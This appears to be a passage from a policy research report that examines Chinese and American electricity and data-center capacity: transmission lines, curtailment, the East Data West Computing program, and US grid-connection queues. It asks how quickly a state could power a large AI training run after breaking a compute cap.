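State Grid built the Qinghai–Henan line to carry only renewable power, but the line has never delivered more than half of its planned annual volume. Dialogue Earth attributes much of the shortfall to prices. Henan bases what it pays on the price of local coal power, whose producers also receive subsidies for keeping plants available. Electricity from Qinghai has to compete with that price even though its sellers must also cover a transmission fee. The coal plants that balance Henan's grid also have trouble adjusting to sudden changes in wind and solar output.

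The Gansu–Shandong line, which combines wind, solar, coal and storage, has done much better. It passed its annual target two months early and ran at full power for 77 days in the summer of 2026, according to 王 (2026), in *前10月陇电入鲁工程送电突破380亿千瓦时*. 李 (2026), in *陇电入鲁工程年送电量超400亿千瓦时*, reports that it sent at most 161 million kilowatt-hours in a day between early October and mid-November. Even on its busiest day in that period, then, the line averaged 6.7 GW, about 1.3 GW below full power.

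Other lines also fill up in summer. A line from Ningxia to Zhejiang ran at full power for 26 days in 2026, when demand in Zhejiang reached a record 136 GW, according to 孔's *“西电入浙”三大特高压工程累计输电量突破9000亿千瓦时* (2026). The previous summer, the main links between regions were full at peak hours, according to the Beijing Power Exchange Center's *2025年电力市场年报* (2026). An annual average of 44 or 51 percent therefore overstates the spare capacity on a hot evening.

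### Curtailment

Wind and solar farms in the west often produce more power than local customers can use and the lines can carry away, so grid operators curtail their output. According to Yu and colleagues, Qinghai, Xinjiang and Gansu curtailed 10 to 17 percent of their solar output in 2025. Wind curtailment was between 4 and 9 percent in those three provinces and in Ningxia, Inner Mongolia and Shaanxi.

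The true rates are probably higher than these reported figures. *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026) includes an estimate of unreported curtailment. It puts total curtailment for the 12 months to June 2026 at about 15 to 30 percent of wind and solar output in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, compared with less than 3 percent in Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Anhui. Its national figure for the first half of 2026 is 26.1 percent, up from 19.7 percent a year earlier.

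Official data put the national curtailment rate just under the government's limit of 10 percent. Logan notes that the government had recently doubled that limit from 5 percent. The new plan for the power system would let some regions waste up to 15 percent, and its count excludes curtailment at certain projects that supply nearby users. The gap between the two national figures depends on how much the idle panels and turbines could have produced, which outsiders have to estimate.

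Qin and Shearer estimate that China discarded 360 TWh of electricity in six months, an average of 83 GW. That is 46 times what a million H100s would need, but much of it comes at the wrong time. Experts interviewed for *新能源行业的收益逻辑和经济性正在重塑* (苏, 2026) say solar farms now routinely discard power around midday. A data center could save some coal by using that power, but it would still need another supply after dark.

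### Rigid trade between provinces

Chinese provinces arrange most of their electricity trade well in advance. In 2025 they exchanged 1,668 TWh across State Grid's territory, about a fifth of the electricity used there. The Beijing Power Exchange Center, which runs this trade, reports that deals made within the month of delivery made up only 101 TWh, or 6 percent. The spot market between provinces, which handles trades at short notice, peaked at 18.7 GW, while longer contracts moved up to 168 GW between regions in the summer.

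Contracts for coal power add to the rigidity. In 2026, coal plants must sign annual contracts for 60 to 70 percent of the electricity they delivered the year before. Qin and Shearer estimate that these contracts amount to about half of the electricity traded on China's power markets. A plant with such a contract can lose money by reducing its output on a windy day, even when cheaper power is available from another province. Coal plants also can't run below a minimum output without shutting down, and restarting is expensive.

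Trade has become somewhat more flexible. Trading within the month grew by a third in 2025. Anhui arranged to receive up to 0.5 GW from Shanghai on summer evenings in exchange for renewable power that Shanghai customers wanted. The new plan would also raise the capacity for provinces to help one another from 80 GW to 120 GW by 2030. Part of the increase would come from paired converters at a single site, which let power pass between two grids that are not synchronized.

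### Coal at the sending end

Coal supplies 42 percent of the electricity on China's direct-current UHV lines, and wind and solar supply about a fifth, according to Yu and colleagues. The 42 percent figure covers the whole direct-current network, although Patel and Liu describe it as coal's share of the power from the large renewable energy bases. The network includes lines from the southwest that carry mostly hydropower, so coal's share on the lines from the north and northwest is probably higher.

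The mix of power that UHV lines carry can differ widely from the mix of installed capacity, as it does in Inner Mongolia. Renewables make up 53 percent of the capacity connected to eastern Inner Mongolia's grid and UHV lines, according to 高 (2026), in *内蒙古特高压累计外送电量突破1万亿千瓦时 可满足约8.85亿人一年生活用电*. But clean energy has provided only a little over 20 percent of the trillion kilowatt-hours that Inner Mongolia's UHV lines have sent out since 2016, partly because much of the wind and solar capacity is new and partly because coal plants have a higher capacity factor.

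Grid operators rely on coal partly because it keeps the flow of power steady. Heavy use of direct-current lines can make a grid unstable when few coal plants or other large rotating generators are running nearby. Eleven planned lines would combine 129 GW of wind and solar with 40 GW of coal. Dialogue Earth argues that this much coal is unnecessary, citing a line from eastern Inner Mongolia to Shandong that has no coal plants of its own and draws on the wider northeastern grid instead. Wind and solar supplied almost 59 percent of that line's electricity in 2024.

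The system's dependence on coal is a failure for the climate, but it would be useful to a state trying to run a data center day and night, since coal plants could keep the line supplied after dark. However, a coal shortage in the north would reduce the east's power supply at the same time.

### What the lines add to a breakout

A data center beside a western power base can connect to the local grid without using a UHV line. It could use midday solar power that would otherwise be wasted and run on coal at night. The government already encourages such local use, and its new plan supports direct connections between renewable plants and computing sites. On a hot evening the data center might still compete with the east for power, because local coal plants would also be supplying the export lines. Diverting enough power for a million H100s would cut exports by 1.8 GW, less than a quarter of the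 capacity of one 8 GW line.

The lines matter more in the east. Shanghai received nearly half of its electricity from elsewhere in 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, and Zhejiang imports about a third. But the eastern provinces also have their own coal plants that sit idle outside peak hours. Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Anhui added about 60 GW of coal capacity between 2022 and mid-2026.

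In spring or autumn, existing lines could deliver the extra power within days or weeks. Even on its busiest autumn day, the Gansu–Shandong line had 1.3 GW of spare capacity, enough to supply about 700,000 H100s. The eight lines from Inner Mongolia had an average of 27 GW unused in 2025. Some of this spare capacity can't be used, because the receiving grid can absorb only so much from each line and enough plants must be running at the sending end. But much of the underuse comes from prices and contracts, which the government could override by ordering State Grid to change the schedule.

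Summer is harder, because a full line cannot carry more at any price. The government would then have to take the power from other users in the east. A million H100s would need power equal to 1.3 percent of Zhejiang's record demand, or about 4 percent of Shanghai's. The government could free that much by closing some factories for a few hours on the evenings when power is shortest. If it could choose when to start, it might also avoid the problem, since a four-month training run fits between one summer and the next.

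New lines would come too late for a breakout lasting about a year, unless construction was already well advanced. Workers finished stringing the wires of the 8 GW line from Gansu to Zhejiang across the Yangtze in October 2026, according to *Achèvement des travaux de pose de lignes à grande portée* (2026). If China broke a compute cap soon afterwards, it might have that power in time. It could not count on the line from Shaanxi to Henan, which Global Transmission's *China's SGCC begins construction of UHVAC project* lists as newly approved. A line at that early stage would affect breakout time only if it opened before the decision to break out, by allowing China to build more large data centers in the east beforehand.

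Even a line with spare capacity delivers its power to a converter station, which may be far from the data center. If the site has no substation or connection to the local grid, getting power there could take many months, even though State Grid can reschedule the long-distance supply in a few days.

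## The East Data West Computing program

China can avoid some of the trouble of sending electricity east by putting data centers near the power plants. Since February 2022 the government has promoted this through East Data West Computing (东数西算), a program to process coastal cities' data in the interior. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, counts it as the country's fourth great transfer project, after those for water, electricity and gas. Besides energy, the interior has cheap land and cool air, which makes servers easier to cool.

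If the program has left behind data centers with working power and cooling but few machines, China could fill them quickly after breaking a compute cap.

### Hubs, rules and money

The program has eight regional hubs containing ten clusters of data centers. Only four of the hubs are remote. Of the other four, three are around the big eastern cities and one covers Chengdu and Chongqing, the largest cities in the west.

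| Hub | Clusters | Reported computing power (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 22.8 (Zhangjiakou, 2024) |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Goal for Wuhu: over 45 by 2027 |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan | 50.6 (Shaoguan, 2024) |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | 18 (Sichuan and Chongqing, 2024) |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Over 150 (2025) |
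| Gansu | Qingyang | 50 (Qingyang, 2024) |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31 (2024) |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 125 (Hohhot, 2026) |

One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. The Guizhou figure is from China Daily (2026). The figure for Hohhot, the city that includes the Horinger cluster, is from 廉 (2026). Hanso compiled the others.

The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, laid out the hubs and sets their standards. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023, coordinates the work. Provinces run their own hubs through special committees, several of them under senior officials. Cities offer subsidies to compete for projects. Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan ($19 million) a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for vouchers that help customers pay for computing. The three state telecom companies are probably the largest investors,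 alongside private firms such as Huawei, which has a campus at Horinger.

The 2022 standards require a PUE below 1.25 in the east and below 1.2 in the west. China's very large facilities, old and new, still averaged 1.34 at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). New data centers at the hubs must also get more than 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources.

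By June 2024, direct investment in the eight hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan. Including the spending it attracted, the total was more than 200 billion yuan. Spending has since sped up. Guizhou alone invested over 22 billion yuan in computing facilities in 2025. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry plans 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by 2030, but that figure covers the whole communications sector. Private companies have been more cautious. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American cloud companies spend about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese ones.

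The energy plan for 2026–2030, released in June 2026, gives the program a second purpose by treating computing as a load on the electricity system, which planners should match with supply. The previous plan listed data centers as infrastructure to be built. The new plan also introduces "green direct connection", a private line from a wind or solar farm to a user. Ma points out that the largest clusters are in regions with high curtailment, and concludes that Beijing wants data centers to absorb the surplus. In May, four government bodies set a 2027 deadline for a system to guarantee AI's energy supply.

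### Why the exaflop totals mislead

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing", the official term for AI computing, at the end of June 2026, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). A year earlier it had 788 EFLOPS, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). The target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS. Dividing 2,185 EFLOPS by the speed of one H100 gives 2.2 million H100e, but China could not use anywhere near that many on one model.

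The total is the sum of the theoretical top speeds of chips spread across many sites. That spread matters because training a large general model from scratch takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, a 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. The report says a small or medium-sized center can train models of up to about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), adapt existing models, or run finished ones.

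China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in mid-2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026). If each had 10,000 H100s, together they would provide 514 EFLOPS, less than a quarter of the national total. Some of these facilities are certainly larger, but many Chinese chips are slower than an H100.

The unit also changes from one announcement to the next. Officials put the total for all data centers at 268 EFLOPS in September 2024, using 32-bit arithmetic, while the 2,185 figure uses the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. An H100 can do about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second and 989 trillion 16-bit ones, so the same chip counts for almost 15 times as much in the newer statistic. In the table above, Ningxia's figure is 16-bit, Zhangjiakou's is 32-bit and most of the others have no label, so the figures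 can't be meaningfully added together.

Even figures for the same date differ. A government data institute counted 2,400 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026), 10 percent more than the ministry did. Targets are even less reliable. Zhongwei's target is 800 EFLOPS by 2027, about 26 times what all of Ningxia had in 2024, and Hanso thinks it is unfeasible.

### Power supply and prices in the west

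Most western data centers get at least part of their power from the public grid, and the nearest big substation may limit how much they can draw. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, a 2026 cover story by Zhao, Fan and Han in the magazine Caixin, reports that planning, approving and building a substation takes three to five years. A large data center takes only 8 to 24 months. In Gui'an, the power authorities had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's grid capacity. Computing already accounts for 26 percent of the local grid's load in Datong, a coal city in Shanxi, and nearly 30 percent of the electricity used in Zhangjiakou.

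In Zhongwei, on the edge of the Tengger Desert, the state power company Datang is building a dedicated supply for the city's computing park. It opened a 500 MW solar farm there in May 2026 and plans to add 1,500 MW of wind by the end of the year. At national average capacity factors, the two would average about 400 MW, enough to run 220,000 H100s and their cooling. Output would vary from almost nothing to 2,000 MW, so the park would still need the grid. Investors believed the solar farm was China's first large project to supply green power directly to computing. The share price of a Datang subsidiary more than doubled in a month, and the subsidiary then had to warn investors that it had no such project in operation.

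At Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, the data center company Centrin combines wind, solar and batteries with a grid connection. The site uses 848 million kilowatt-hours of its own green power a year, an average of 97 MW. But running all night on batteries is expensive, because a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 2,500 megawatt-hours of storage to run for 14 hours without wind, sun or grid power.

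Coal therefore supplies much of the rest through the grid. Zhongwei's park got a little over 65 percent of its electricity from green sources in 2025. A data center can meet the 80 percent rule over a year and still depend on coal on a given night. Hanso notes that officials struggle to check where the electricity comes from. A government that had broken a compute cap could also suspend the rule.

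The new wind and solar farms should lower Zhongwei's electricity price to 0.36 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, 20 percent below the local average. In Chifeng, Inner Mongolia, Tencent has run a small trial in an industrial park where electricity is 40 percent cheaper.

Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also reportedly subsidize up to half the electricity bill of large data centers that use Chinese chips, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025). By Rhodium's estimate, a Huawei system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so even at half price its owner would pay 25 percent more for electricity than the owner of an Nvidia system paying full price. The government has since required data centers with state support to use only Chinese chips, even if that means replacing foreign ones in unfinished projects.

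Cheap electricity has been a weaker attraction than the planners hoped, because chips and construction cost far more than operation. The planners justified the program partly by arguing that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. Electricity is only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400 MW AI facility, according to an estimate cited in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a 2026 article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

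### Empty racks and unsuitable machines

Irene and Nick go too far when they call the program fake because most of the computing is still in or near the rich eastern cities. Only two of the ten provinces and municipalities with the most computing, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, are in the west. But the west as a whole had about a third of China's AI computing in mid-2026, or some 710 EFLOPS, whereas in 2022 the east had 80 percent of all computing, though the two figures do not cover exactly the same machines. The east still has 56 percent and continues to build. According to *Backlash vs boom* (Chen 2026), Jiashan, a county on the border of Shanghai, has opened the first half of a 5 billion yuan center for training AI models.

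Some western sites have struggled to find customers. In May 2025 a Beijing industry association reported that only 34 to 41 percent of the racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters were in use. An official newspaper described an AI center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city that had filled less than half its racks with servers and used less than 30 percent of those servers' capacity. Local governments had rushed to build with little idea of who would rent the machines. CAICT's 2025 report found wide differences in use and singled out centers that local governments or state investment companies had built.

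Many of the machines are also unsuitable for AI. Hanso reports that western centers often store data instead of processing it, which led Chinese analysts to call the program "East Data West Storage". Some centers had only ordinary processors but received jobs written for AI chips. Others ran different operating systems or lacked the software that customers needed. Centers in Zhongwei mostly rented out rack space.

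Network costs put off many customers. A private line running at 1 gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be three-quarters of the total cost of a job. Data from Qingyang travels west to Lanzhou before it turns back toward the coast. Delay is a problem for services that must respond instantly, but less so when the site is near a big city. Signals between Ulanqab and Beijing, which are 300 kilometers apart, take 4.2 milliseconds.

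Network delay matters very little for training at a single site, since no user is waiting for an answer. The difficulty is getting the training data there. At 1 gigabit per second, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes three months to arrive. Companies sometimes ship hard drives instead, and a state in a hurry could do the same.

A shortage of technicians would be harder to fix. In 2021, 87.5 percent of China's data center specialists worked in the north, east and south of the country. Western cities have been catching up, and Hohhot has trained more than 20,000 people for the industry. For a few large sites, the government could also send experienced crews from the coast.

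Demand has grown a great deal since the worst reports. Chinese AI services processed about 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day in March 2026, more than a thousand times the figure for early 2024. In *2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告*, IDC and Inspur expect the world's supply of AI computing to fall further behind demand until 2027. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed equipment, so fewer buildings should sit empty.

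By June 2026, 71.4 percent of racks nationwide had equipment in them. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) calls this a "utilization rate", but the Chinese term, 上架率, refers only to how full the racks are, and the machines in them may be idle.

### Training one model across distant sites

A state whose chips are spread across many sites might try to train one model on all of them. In the simplest method, each site keeps a full copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the sites exchange and average their corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every site must send about a terabyte per step.

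A 1-gigabit-per-second line would take more than two hours to carry a terabyte. A 400-gigabit channel, of the kind China has been adding to its trunk network, would take 20 seconds, and ten such channels would take two seconds. Distance adds little delay, because light crosses 2,000 kilometers of fiber in about 10 milliseconds. The sites could also exchange corrections less often, which reduces traffic but can make training less effective.

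China says its data centers can already work together over long distances. The Future Network Test Facility, a state research network that opened in December 2025, links 40 cities over 55,000 kilometers of fiber and reserves capacity so that data arrives on a predictable schedule. According to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a data center company's summary of press reports, computing sites up to 2,000 kilometers apart reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. The project's director, Liu Yunjie, says each training step for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it.

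In Liu's other example, the network carried 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in under 1.6 hours, a job that Liu says would take 699 days on the ordinary internet. The transfer ran at about 100 gigabits per second, which is fast but not unusual for a research network. The 699-day figure implies a connection of less than 10 megabits per second, slower than most home broadband, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the network's advantage. At 100 gigabits per second, the terabyte in the example above would take 80 seconds to send, five times as long as Liu's entire training step. The training test must therefore have used more bandwidth, a smaller model or less frequent exchanges.

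The published claims omit most of the details needed to judge them: how many chips took part, what kind they were, how many of the 40 cities were involved, and what the 98 percent measures. It is also unclear whether anyone trained a model to completion. Liu says a typical large run takes more than 500,000 steps, which would be about 93 days at 16 seconds per step. In a convincing test, researchers would train a model for weeks, report every interruption, and compare the finished model with one trained at a single site.

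At the end of 2025, the national computing platform could assign work to only 110 EFLOPS, about 7 percent of the country's AI computing. Assigning separate jobs to different centers is much easier than making the centers work together on one job. In a December 2025 trial, State Grid and China Telecom moved AI tasks from 104 processors in Shanghai to a site in Fujian within three minutes. Those processors were running trained models rather than training new ones, and the move freed only 50 kilowatts.

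Differences in chips between sites are a further obstacle. If every site has to finish a step before any can start the next, the run goes only as fast as the slowest site, and a failure at one can stop all the others. It looks feasible to combine several large sites with the same chips and good fiber links, with some loss of speed, but not hundreds of small, mismatched ones for a single urgent run. China would usually do better to truck the chips to a few big sites, unless it wanted to keep them dispersed to avoid detection.

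### Room for more chips

China had 15.56 million standard racks by October 2026, according to 华龙网's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二！一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026). A standard rack is a statistical unit of 2.5 kilowatts of IT power, so the total is about 39 GW. If 28.6 percent of the racks were still empty, as in June, the empty ones had room for about 11 GW of equipment.

Electricity use gives a rough check on how much data center space is unused. The racks in service in mid-2025 could have drawn about 38 GW at full load, including cooling. Estimates of the electricity China's computing facilities used that year range from 170 billion kilowatt-hours, in CAICT's *绿色算力发展研究报告（2026年）*, to 196 billion, from Zhao and colleagues. That is an average of 19 to 22 GW, or 50 to 60 percent of the maximum. Data centers always keep some spare capacity, and some sites may not have had their full power supply yet, but the figures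 are consistent with a lot of unused space.

A million H100s, at 1.5 kilowatts each, would fill 600,000 standard racks, about 13 percent of the empty ones. Chinese chips with the same computing power might fill a third of the empty racks.

Most of that space would not suit a large training cluster. A server with eight H100s draws about 12 kilowatts, nearly as much as five standard racks. In a hall designed for ordinary servers, technicians would have to spread the AI servers out, which lengthens the cables between them, or install new power and cooling equipment. Older storage sites are also unlikely to have the liquid cooling that CAICT considers essential for dense AI centers. Many of the empty racks are in buildings too small for a large cluster.

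The ministry's 71.4 percent is a single national average, not broken down by size of site, cooling or available power. If a tenth of the empty racks were suitable (an assumption, since nobody has published a count), they could hold about 740,000 H100s, or Chinese chips equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s. The government could make more room by removing ordinary servers from larger sites, where the power connection would remain. It could find these sites through the National Data Administration's platform, which monitors 1,129 computing facilities.

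The program has therefore probably left China with enough powered space for a run on 100,000 H100s, which needs 1.3 percent of the empty racks. Whether a million would fit without months of rebuilding depends on how many of those racks are in large, modern halls. The best evidence of half-empty clusters in the west is from early 2025, and customers may have filled the most suitable halls first.

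## What holds up new power for AI in the United States

Many American data center developers wait longer for electricity than for the building. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor reports that the shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most of the country, while the average wait for power is four years, according to an estimate by the property firm JLL. The wait for power was 12 to 18 months in 2022.

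Several bodies share control of the process. A local utility owns the wires and deals with the customer. In much of the country, a regional grid operator plans the transmission network and runs the electricity market. The two most important here are PJM, which covers Washington, D.C., and 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, and ERCOT, which covers most of Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states, though most of the Texas grid is outside its control. State commissions regulate the utilities.

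### From application to connection

A developer begins by asking the utility for a certain number of megawatts at a specific site. Most utilities used to handle these requests one by one, with no standard process. Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection*, explain that developers now often submit the same project in several places and build wherever they can connect first. Requests cost little, and some analysts think there are ten times as many requests as data centers that will be built.

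Texas has tried to discourage this. Under a 2025 state law, large customers must pay at least $100,000 for a study, prove that they control the land and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. They must also post $50,000 per megawatt, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. A site with 100,000 H100s needs 180 MW, so it would have to post $9 million, which is very little compared with the several billion dollars its chips cost.

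In the grid study, which comes next, engineers model how power would flow at peak demand with the data center running, and look for lines or transformers that would overload. They also need to know how the site reacts to faults. In Virginia, brief disturbances have made data centers switch to backup power all at once, which left the grid with more generation than load. Utilities that study projects one at a time often have to redo their studies, because each study assumes earlier projects will go ahead, and many later withdraw.

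ERCOT has replaced this method with batches. By June 2026 it had received requests for more than 438 GW, five times its grid's record demand, and nearly 90 percent of them came from data centers (ERCOT, 2026). The first group, called Batch Zero, had to submit technical documents by July 10, 2026. ERCOT planned to tell each project in the spring of 2027 how much power it could have, collect financial commitments by June, and publish the list of grid upgrades that autumn. A developer in the batch would therefore wait more than a year for the final plan, and any construction on the grid would come after that.

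The uncertainty grew in July, when the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of the projects and ERCOT paused the study to verify more than 300 of them. ERCOT hoped to file its reports by December 10. Its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) kept the April 9, 2027 deadline for the study results, but ERCOT did not yet know how the delay would affect them. Projects that missed the first batch can apply for the next one in the summer of 2027.

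After the study, if the nearest substation has room, the utility may only need to build a short line and install a transformer. If the data center would overload the regional network, the utility has to build new transmission lines, which typically takes five to ten years. Powell and colleagues compare this with the six to twelve months they estimate it takes to design and build a data center, which is shorter than the trade magazine's estimate.

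Equipment can take almost as long to get as the permits. In mid-2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. High-voltage circuit breakers also have long backlogs. Manufacturers build large transformers to order for a specific voltage and site, so a utility cannot simply take one from another project.

Finally, the utility connects the site, often in stages. xAI's data center in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site to power it until the utility finished its upgrades.

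### The separate queue for power plants

Power plants have their own queue, and articles about data centers often cite its much longer waiting times. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's latest count, which the American Public Power Association summarized in July 2026, plants totaling 2,061 GW were waiting to connect. That is more than one and a half times the combined capacity of all plants now operating in the country. Most of the waiting plants will never be built. Of the capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2020, they had withdrawn 75 percent by the end of 2025, and only 13 percent was running.

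The queue has started to shrink. It peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023, and several operators signed a record volume of connection agreements in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that plants completed in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years previously. Waits in PJM are much longer, averaging over eight years in 2025, according to an analysis by the research group RMI cited in Quartz (2026).

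Waits for large consumers are harder to measure because no comparable national record of their requests exists. Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist report waits of up to seven years in *Large Load Reform*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) cite quoted delivery times for gas turbines of four to seven years, depending on the model. They use three years as the fastest delivery a manufacturer has offered.

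| What has to arrive | Typical wait | Longer cases |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power for a data center, from first request | 4 years | 7 years |
| Connection agreement for a power plant | Over 3 years | |
| Operation of a power plant, from first request | 4.8 years | Over 8 years (PJM) |
| New large gas turbine | 4 to 7 years | |
| Large power transformer | About 2.5 years (2025) | |

These waits partly overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the total. For instance, a utility can order a transformer while it is still acquiring land for a line. Where existing power plants have enough spare capacity, a data center only has to wait for the wires.

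Where they don't, the queues for new customers and new power plants affect each other, because the grid operator cannot promise firm power to a new customer until someone builds more generation. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM has proposed to study consumers and power plants together in a single one-year review. That would shorten the paperwork, but construction would take as long as before.

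### How large the shortage is

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave the best-known example of the problem in a podcast in the autumn of 2025, when he said that the company risked having chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He called this the problem of the day and said that Microsoft lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling. He did not say how many chips were waiting or for how long. The remark shows that chips can arrive before there is a place to run them, even at one of the richest companies in the world. It is usually quoted as evidence of an electricity shortage, but it does not show how much of the delay was due to power.

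That year, Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers would need about 65 GW by 2028. It subtracted about 15 GW that the grid could supply soon and 6 GW for data centers already under construction, which left a shortfall of roughly 44 GW. This calculation subtracts only the easiest sources of supply, and the bank expected on-site gas turbines, fuel cells and converted Bitcoin mines to fill much of the gap.

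PJM's auctions provide more concrete evidence. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available in a future year, and also pays customers who promise to use less when supply is tight. It counts each plant only for the power it can be expected to supply when the grid is under strain, a measure close to firm capacity. The December 2025 auction, for the year starting in June 2027, was the first in which the whole region failed to meet its reliability requirement. PJM secured 134,479 MW, and even with the capacity that some utilities supply themselves, the region was about 6.5 GW short (PJM, 2025).

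The next auction, held in July 2026 for the year starting June 2028, did no better. It left the region 6,831 MW short of its requirement of 156 GW, a gap of a little over 4 percent, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt-day, yet the auction attracted only about 525 MW of new resources, as Utility Dive reported. The cap protects customers from high prices but also reduces the incentive to build. Even at a higher price, few developers could have had a new plant running by 2028 because of the queue.

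The shortfall would raise the risk of grid emergencies on the worst days, but it does not mean there will be blackouts. PJM (2026) still expects a reserve margin of 14.7 percent, against a target of 20 percent. The requirement also depends on how many data centers the utilities expect. PJM planned an emergency purchase of about 6,800 MW, but utilities have since cut their forecasts for large consumers. Jefferies analysts cited in Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026) estimate that the purchase could now be as small as 630 MW. If they are right, more than nine-tenths of the planned purchase was for data centers that the utilities no longer expect by the time of the shortfall. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), PJM wants to begin buying in March 2027 and will recalculate the amount first.

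National assessments have similar weaknesses. The Department of Energy warned in July 2025 that the risk of outages could be 100 times higher by 2030. It assumed that 104 GW of old plants would close on schedule, that 50 GW of data centers would be added, and that the only new plants would be those already well advanced. But owners can postpone closures and developers can start new plants before 2030, so the result is closer to a worst case than a forecast. At the time, the department was also arguing for keeping coal plants open.

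The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards under FERC's oversight, published its latest ten-year assessment in January 2026. It expects summer peak demand in the United States and Canada to rise by 224 GW over the decade, much of it from data centers. It found that 13 of 23 regions could struggle to keep enough supply in reserve. NERC starts from utilities' forecasts, which treat data center requests very differently. In a 2024 survey of 24 utilities that Powell and colleagues cite, ten counted every requested megawatt, eight counted part, and six counted none.

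The evidence points to a regional shortage of firm capacity that will get worse if most of the planned data centers are built. AI data centers worldwide had a total power capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The requests in Texas alone are now more than ten times that.

### The case that power is a lesser problem

In December 2025, Ho, Edelman, You and Denain of the research group Epoch AI argued that almost everyone was exaggerating the problem. Much of their case is that chips cost so much more than the electricity they use that AI companies can afford to pay several times the usual price for power. The companies can therefore use sources that are too expensive for ordinary factories.

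According to Newkirk and colleagues, an H100 rents for about $2.40 an hour and uses roughly 1 kilowatt on average during training, including cooling. At their Houston grid price of 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 6 cents an hour. They put the cost from an off-grid solar and battery system in West Texas at 27 cents. The owner would pay about five times as much for electricity, but the increase equals only 9 percent of the chip's rent.

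Experience since then has mostly supported the Epoch researchers. The record power capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which would hardly have been possible if a shortage of electricity had stopped the largest projects. Their argument is weaker over a period of months. A company that offers more money for a gas turbine may get one that another customer had ordered, but manufacturers take years to expand their factories.

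The grid also has plenty of room outside its busiest hours. Planners build enough plants and lines to meet the annual peak, so much of that equipment is idle at other times. In Texas, 42 percent of capacity went unused for half of 2024, according to Works in Progress. In a February 2025 study, Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated how much new demand could fit into this space. They used nine years of hourly demand data for 22 regions that cover about 95 percent of the US peak. In each region, they added a constant new load and assumed it would cut its consumption whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the seasonal peak the grid had already served.

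The amount of new demand the grid can take depends on how much interruption the new customers accept. It could take 76 GW if they gave up 0.25 percent of their electricity over the year, 98 GW at 0.5 percent, and 126 GW at 1 percent. A loss of 0.5 percent equals 44 hours of use at full power, but the cuts would be partial and spread over more hours, with each cut lasting about two hours on average.

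An AI training run could withstand such cuts, because the operator can save the model's state, slow down or pause the chips, and continue later. A site with batteries or diesel generators might not have to pause at all. Stopping and restarting thousands of chips wastes some time, though.

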